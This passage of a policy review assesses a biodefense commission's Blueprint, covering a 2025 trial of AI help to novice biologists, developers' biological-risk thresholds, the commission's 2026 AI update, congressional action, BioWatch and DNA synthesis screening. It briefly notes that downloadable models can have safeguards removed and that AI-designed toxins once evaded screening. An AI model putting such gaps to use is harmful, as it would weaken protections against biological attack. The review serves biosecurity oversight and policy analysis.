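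These findings count against the Commission's claim about novel pathogens, at least for the tools of that time. But the committee was still hearing evidence in October 2024, and its conclusions depend on gaps in knowledge and data that may since have narrowed. The committee also focused on specialist design tools, so its findings don't show whether a chatbot can make up for a beginner's lack of laboratory skill.

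*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested that directly. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They had eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work through, without instruction, five tasks that model the skills needed to produce a virus. Of these participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safety filters off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI.

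| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell culture task, among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Four people with AI and five without it completed the three core tasks, which is the main result. The difference is not statistically significant, and neither is the difference in cell culture for the full group. The AI group got further on average, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. But the models often gave wrong answers on a task that involved analyzing DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

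So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but it doesn't show that the models were no help. It also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which someone working alone would have to do.

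The results don't show how much risk current models pose. Participants used older models until they received GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended. Newer biology tools make fewer errors in analyzing sequences, one of the main weaknesses that Hong and colleagues found. People are also getting better at using AI. In the trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, though a photograph can show a problem that a beginner can't describe. The researchers warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. Because they studied beginners, they couldn't measure how much AI helps people with training, who can spot wrong answers and ask better questions.

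### What Anthropic says about newer models

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. The lower one concerns help with making existing weapons, and the higher one concerns novel weapons. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher.

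Anthropic's judgment of another model, Claude Mythos 5, is more worrying. The company decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed the higher threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help groups with ample resources, whom Hong and colleagues did not study.

Anthropic is judging its own products here, and as a precaution it can treat a model as having reached a threshold even if no one has measured how much the model helps a person in a laboratory. The company also says it is uncertain about its finding that a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 5, would give only limited help. Even so, these assessments are a good reason not to rely on a trial from 2025. The Commission's claim that AI can help people develop biological weapons went beyond its evidence in 2024, but it is easier to defend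 now.

How much a model helps an attacker also depends on its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes one model offered in two forms. The form for general use has extra safeguards that block certain biology tasks. Recommendation 10 would not require developers to add them. Such safeguards also give no protection once a model can be downloaded, because users can then modify it and run it without the developer's oversight.

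### The Commission's 2026 revision

The Commission discussed the subject again at a public meeting in Washington on June 4, 2026. The agenda in the Atlantic Council's *Pandora's prompt* (2026) lists four panels: how AI might help someone who wants a weapon to make one, how it changes the behavior of states and terrorists, what defenses the country needs beyond synthesis screening, and whether outside evaluators can see enough of the computing systems behind AI. The speakers included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and researchers from RAND and other organizations.

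On July 7, the Commission announced in *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) that it had made AI the sixteenth technology priority of the Apollo Program for Biodefense. The other fifteen date from 2021, and Homeland Security Today's *Biodefense Commission Adds AI as New Technology Priority in Preparedness Effort* notes that AI is the first addition. The update is a few pages long but covers much more than recommendation 10 and item 8d.

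| Subject | Blueprint, 2024 | Update, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing AI models | Nothing specific | Secure facilities for testing leading, openly available and specialist biology models before deployment |
| Measuring risk | A yearly assessment by a federal committee | Standard benchmarks and repeatable trials of how much AI adds to a person's ability to cause harm |
| Screening | Sellers and users of synthetic DNA and RNA | Adaptive screening that also covers cloud laboratories and benchtop machines |
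| Tracing AI designs | Nothing specific | Watermarks, and tools that distinguish natural sequences from AI-made ones |
| Defensive AI | A few separate items | Disease surveillance, diagnostics, medical countermeasures and attribution |

The update also calls for the government to tell developers more about biological threats, so that they can build better safeguards, and for federal agencies to get access to advanced commercial models. Ridge told Homeland Security Today that the federal government is "simply not equipped" for such rapid advances.

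The Commission's use of evidence has improved less than its proposals. It writes that controlled trials have shown that people with modest scientific backgrounds produce significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they can use a leading AI model. It gives no source for this, and a better plan may not lead to success in a laboratory. It doesn't mention the trial by Hong and colleagues, which had appeared five months earlier. Three of its sources are OpenAI announcements, and another is an open letter whose first listed author is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. OpenAI could gain business if federal agencies followed the advice to use advanced commercial models, so independent evidence would have strengthened the case.

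The emphasis on testing is still a clear improvement on recommendation 10, since a yearly risk assessment depends on the quality of its measurements. But the update has no budget and, unlike the Blueprint's action items, doesn't name a law to amend or an official to do the work. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense points out that no federal framework requires developers to evaluate biological risk before they release a model. It asks for investment in testing facilities, but not for a law that would make developers use them.

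## How have Congress and the White House responded?

Congress has enacted very little of the Blueprint. Asha George, the Commission's executive director, credits the Blueprint with two provisions of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, both concerning how the Pentagon runs its own biodefense. Most of the larger proposals have made no progress, and the Trump administration has done the opposite of what the Blueprint recommends on White House staffing.

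| Proposal in the Blueprint | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| National Security Advisor leads biodefense, with a deputy | Not acted on |
| Permanent directorate in the National Security Council | Reversed: the White House closed the unit in 2025 |
| Pandemic office stays and gets more duties | Reversed in 2025, partly restored in July 2026 |
| National Biodefense Strategy revised every four years | Not acted on: the 2022 version still stands |
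| One biodefense budget request | Not acted on |
| Regular Pentagon biodefense reviews | Adopted in law |
| Stronger defenses against animal disease | Partly adopted |
| Replacement for BioWatch | Not acted on: the old system still runs |
| Synthesis screening tied to federal grants (item 8d) | Partly adopted in 2024, under revision since May 2025 |
| Yearly assessment of AI and biology (Recommendation 10) | Not acted on |

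### Reception and hearings

Axios, which reported the story first, described the proposals much as the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense did and quoted no critics, but it questioned whether Congress would pass any of them. The health department's online library for emergency planners lists the Commission's report, which helps officials find it but does not commit anyone to following its advice.

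The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wrote a companion handbook to prompt congressional committees to act. For each recommendation, the handbook proposes a hearing topic, the committees that should hold the hearing, witnesses and a few questions. The hearing on White House leadership would call current and former National Security Advisors, along with the people who coordinated the responses to Ebola, COVID-19 and mpox. For attribution, the handbook names ten committees that would share the subject. In one of the suggested questions, the Commission acknowledges that most committees are "unwilling to cede jurisdiction".

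Congress has since held at least three hearings on related subjects. Two months after the launch, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee held one on federally funded research on dangerous viruses. The hearing came out of an investigation that the committee's chairman, Gary Peters, and its senior Republican, Rand Paul, were already conducting. Gerald Parker, an ex officio member of the Commission, testified but said the views were his own. He supported the White House's new oversight policy for such research and asked Congress to make it mandatory and to consider an independent biosafety authority. The printed record, *Risky Research* (2025), has an appendix of more than 800 pages. The appendix's contents list includes the National Biodefense Strategy and the Pentagon's biodefense review, but not the Blueprint.

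The Blueprint featured more clearly in a House hearing on agroterrorism on September 16, 2025. The official House record lists George as a witness, alongside a university president and two veterinarians. She submitted the Blueprint with her testimony and criticized both BioWatch and the government's neglect of animal and plant disease.

On December 17, 2025, a House subcommittee took up the subject of Recommendation 10. The witnesses included a Johns Hopkins biosecurity researcher (Pannu, 2025, *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*). The hearing also showed how hard it has become to separate biodefense from the wider fight over public health. In a statement from the House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2025), Yvette Clarke, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, complained that Republicans wouldn't call Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. to testify about the measles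 outbreak. She asked how Congress could deal with future AI threats if its leaders ignored current health crises.

### How much influence can the Commission claim?

The best evidence of influence is George's (2025) testimony to the subcommittee, in *Surveying the Threat of Agroterrorism*, that two ideas in the defense act came from the Blueprint. The act requires the Pentagon to review its biodefense posture in 2026 and 2029. It also raises the rank of the assistant secretary responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defense, who now works across the policy and acquisition offices.

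Congress passed the act in December 2024, seven months after the Blueprint's launch, which is consistent with the Blueprint having influenced it. But the Pentagon had already completed one such review in 2023, so Congress was repeating an exercise that predated the Blueprint. The Commission also has an interest in claiming credit for the provisions, which may not have achieved much yet. In September 2026 the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* was still urging the administration to order an update of the 2023 review, which suggests that the one due in 2026 had not appeared.

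President Trump's 2025 tax and spending law directed an additional $233 million, through fiscal year 2030, to animal disease laboratories, preparedness grants and a vaccine bank. George points out that the Commission had already proposed the grants and the vaccine bank in 2017. The stockpile for animal diseases, for which the Blueprint seeks more money, received $6.5 million in fiscal year 2025, about half a million more than in 2023.

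Other bills resemble the Blueprint but have a different origin. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress created, backs a bill to set up a White House biotechnology office that would simplify regulation and write a national strategy every five years. NSCEB's summary of the bill, *National Biotechnology Initiative Act 2025* (2025), ties provisions to the commission's own numbered recommendations. The commission's website also promotes a bill for a national center on manufacturing biological medicines.

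A House bill from June 2025 would add a biological attribution strategy to the government's health security plans. The bill resembles the Commission's proposals on attribution, but AIP's entry for it, *To provide for inclusion of a biological attribution strategy* (2025), lists only one cosponsor, a Democrat, and shows no connection to the Blueprint.

In February 2026, a working group at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published much the same diagnosis as the Commission. In *Protecting Americans from Biological Threats*, Paul Friedrichs, who led the White House pandemic office under Biden, and his colleagues want to reverse what they call the decline of the biodefense enterprise (Friedrichs, Morrison and colleagues, 2026). Their recommendations, as reposted by The Republic of Agora (2026), include a new unit for biological threats under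 the Director of National Intelligence and a biopreparedness office within the National Security Council. The office would have authority to integrate agencies' budgets, which is more than the Commission would give the National Security Advisor.

Former officials agree on much of this, so a future law to strengthen White House leadership wouldn't by itself prove that the Commission had persuaded anyone. The Commission may also have influence through people who move from it into government. Parker went from the Commission to the White House in early 2025 but stayed only a few months.

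### White House leadership

By the end of Biden's term, as many as 30 people at the White House worked on biological security, according to *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), a Washington Post story reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The pandemic office alone had 15 employees at its peak in 2024. Most of these people left after Trump returned to office. News outlets reported in February 2025 that Parker would run the pandemic office, but Think Global Health says he instead became the National Security Council's senior director for biosecurity and pandemic response.

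In *The State of U.S. Biodefense*, a speech to the commissioners on May 8, 2025, George (2025) said she hoped Parker could set up the White House coordinating council that the Commission had wanted since 2015. Parker resigned in July, leaving both his directorate and the pandemic office empty, although Congress had created the pandemic office by law.

For the next year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the White House relied on a changing group of temporary staff. They included an Air Force doctor, two CIA employees with little background in the field, a part-time worker from the research organization RAND, and a junior fellow who had no security clearance. At times nobody worked exclusively on biosecurity. This account comes from anonymous former officials, but the White House did not address the reporters' questions about staffing.

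In July 2026, during a large Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the administration appointed Sara Brenner, a former Food and Drug Administration official, to lead the pandemic office. Rachel Idowu, an epidemiologist who had worked on the 2014 Ebola outbreak, returned to the National Security Council. Former officials interviewed for NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* praised both women but said they needed a full staff, and one said that nobody could run the pandemic office alone.

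The administration says three White House councils now share the work so that they can cover both foreign and domestic needs. Its spokesperson told NOTUS that it was also correcting "the damaging Biden approach of prolonged lockdowns and vaccine mandates". Disagreement with Biden's approach is a reason to change policy, but it doesn't explain why the office needed no staff.

The Atlantic Council, which hosts the Commission, makes a better case for part of the reorganization. It argues that moving pandemic work into the National Security Council put it where it belongs, beside the rest of biodefense, and that presidents have always arranged these duties differently. The Blueprint also complained that two offices divided the job, but the Commission wanted to keep both and give a senior deputy enough staff to coordinate them. The Atlantic Council accepts that the cuts have left too few people,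 and it repeats the call to put the National Security Advisor in charge.

The intelligence proposals have fared no better. The Commission asked for a manager for biological threats and more scientists, but reorganizations have broken up parts of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security that dealt with such threats. In April 2024, shortly before the Blueprint came out, Congress renewed Section 702 for only two years, keeping the kind of expiry date that the Commission wants to remove.

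### Strategy and money

The National Biodefense Strategy dates from 2022, so a four-year review would have fallen due in 2026. The Atlantic Council was still asking for a revision in September. On April 21, 2026, Senators Tim Kaine and Ted Budd introduced the U.S. Senate's *Engineering Biology Readiness Act* (2026), which would keep some pressure on the White House. Kaine's office says in *Kaine & Budd Introduce Bill to Boost Safety and Security* that the bill renews the requirement for a strategy, but the bill's official title describes a narrower change, extending the annual briefings on the strategy. The bill went to the same committee that had held the hearing on risky research.

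Congress had already required the budget tally in 2021, so it was not a result of the Blueprint. The Commission noted in the handbook that nobody had yet used the tally to decide what to spend, and that still seems to be true. When George compared departments' spending in September 2025, she used fiscal year 2022 figures of $8.4 billion for the health department and $700 million for Agriculture. Five months later, the CSIS working group asked for an integrated investment plan, which also suggests that the government didn't have one.

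The Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, found that biosecurity spending across several departments peaked in 2024 and declined slightly in Trump's first year, and that the administration has proposed further cuts. The Commission had wanted the budget to be easier to follow, but the think tank said that reorganizations had made it harder.

Long-term funding for medical countermeasures depends on Congress and would most naturally go in the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which authorizes many of the federal programs for health emergencies. Parts of the act lapsed in September 2023, and its renewal was stalled when the Blueprint appeared. A year later, George said in her speech to the commissioners that Congress didn't need anyone's permission to start drafting. In February 2026, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) was still answering a request for comments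 on what a renewal should contain. ASM's requests included a provision on wastewater monitoring from the Senate's 2023 bill.

George's 2025 speech contains the Commission's fullest judgment of the cuts. She described agencies as "disintegrating, disappearing, changing, and moving" and said that biological intelligence was weak and the ability to trace attacks was compromised. She gave no figures and admitted that the facts changed almost daily. She did not oppose cuts in principle. The Commission has long wanted to close programs that don't work, and she said that if Elon Musk called for advice on efficiency, "we would take that call". She objected to the administration cutting programs without making sure that somebody still did the work.

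The Commission remained dissatisfied in 2026. Participants at its April meeting raised concerns about cuts to research and global health, according to the University of Michigan's *National Biodefense Leaders Call for Coordination and Stable Public Health Support* (2026). A later brief, listed in the Atlantic Council's *about the commission*, marks 25 years since the anthrax letters and describes the country in its title as still unprepared for an attack.

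### BioWatch

In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security ended its second attempt to replace BioWatch after seven years. The existing network still covers about 35 metropolitan areas, tests for five biological agents and costs more than $80 million a year. George told the House subcommittee that the department was no closer to a better system than it had been when she testified there six years earlier. She expects hospital admissions to reveal an attack long before BioWatch does.

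George's testimony also shows why the Blueprint's main threat was weak. The Commission wanted Congress to shut down BioWatch if the department missed a deadline for replacing it, but she called it a "political reality" that Congress won't end the program without a replacement. The Commission had already accepted this in a 2021 report. If the department knows this too, it has little reason to worry about missing a deadline.

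The administration's 2026 budget proposed closing the office that runs BioWatch and moving its programs elsewhere in the department. George did not object, provided that the money was still spent on countering weapons of mass destruction and Congress received a yearly report.

In November 2026, The New York Times published an article on the failure to modernize BioWatch. In *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?*, Mauroni (2026) dismisses the headline, which said America remained vulnerable, as "click-bait", though he also calls the government's program "not particularly deep or sophisticated". He thinks the public debate is confused partly because people use "biodefense" and "biosecurity" for efforts that cover only the response to an attack.

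### Synthesis screening

The White House screening framework of April 2024 has a purchasing rule much like the one in item 8d, but the framework was called for by Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, not by the Blueprint. Officials were writing it while the Commission was finishing its report. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. In May 2025, he signed an order on the safety of biological research that required officials to revise or replace the framework by August.

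A year after the deadline, they had not published a new version. A White House official told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the Biden policy was inadequate and technically limited, and that the administration was working to strengthen it. The technical criticism has some merit, since many AI-designed toxins got past existing screening before Microsoft researchers patched the gaps. But that is a reason to update the rules quickly, and the delay has left sellers and laboratories unsure which rules they will have to follow.

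New guidelines on risky pathogen research, due under the same order, were also late. A former official blamed turnover among the White House staff who handle these issues. The administration released the guidelines in the summer of 2026, though some scientists consider them vague.

The administration's stated aims are close to the Commission's. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for every institution with federal research funding to use DNA and RNA suppliers that screen both orders and customers. It also proposes to enforce this requirement rather than rely on voluntary declarations, and to create a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. The important difference is that item 8d would write the requirement into five laws. A new president can withdraw or suspend an executive policy, as happened here, but needs Congress to repeal a statute. The delay is a good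 argument for the Commission's approach.

### AI and biology

The Trump administration began by removing obstacles to AI development, and when it revoked the 2023 order, it also ended the order's biological safeguards. It became more cautious in the spring of 2026, after new models proved able to break into computer networks, and accepted the kind of government oversight of unreleased models that it had earlier rejected. OpenAI has since briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Politico reported in August that the White House was starting an initiative with its cybersecurity office and a senior health official. The Pentagon is using AI to study billions of changes to antibodies to speed up defenses against new forms of the coronavirus.

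None of these steps carries out Recommendation 10, which calls for a federal committee to assess the risks every year and send the results to Congress. Private briefings may give officials more current information than a yearly document would, but they leave Congress and the public with little to check.

The Kaine and Budd bill is closer to what the Commission recommended. According to Congress Docket's *Analysis and recommendations relating to engineering biology risks*, the bill would add an analysis of engineering biology to the government's next biodefense threat assessment after it became law. The analysis would cover misuse and accidents involving materials, methods, tools or information, and include recommendations. The Commission wanted an annual review centered on AI, whereas the bill makes the analysis part of an assessment that comes out every two years. The bill's approach has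 the advantage of keeping the subject with the people who assess other biological threats instead of giving it to a committee on AI.

By the summer of 2026, several groups, including the Commission, had more ambitious plans. According to Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, a RAND report proposes nine measures, including limits on who can use the most dangerous biological data. *Deterrence by Resilience*, by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues at Harvard (2026), covers general AI models, specialist biology tools, synthesis screening and attribution, and includes an appendix of proposed legislation. If Congress acts on AI and biology, it can draw on more detailed proposals than the three action items in Recommendation 10.

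Raj Panjabi, a commissioner and former White House biosecurity official, has also gone further than the Blueprint. He argued in October that voluntary safeguards are not enough. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) wrote that the government needs "clear triggers for action before a crisis".
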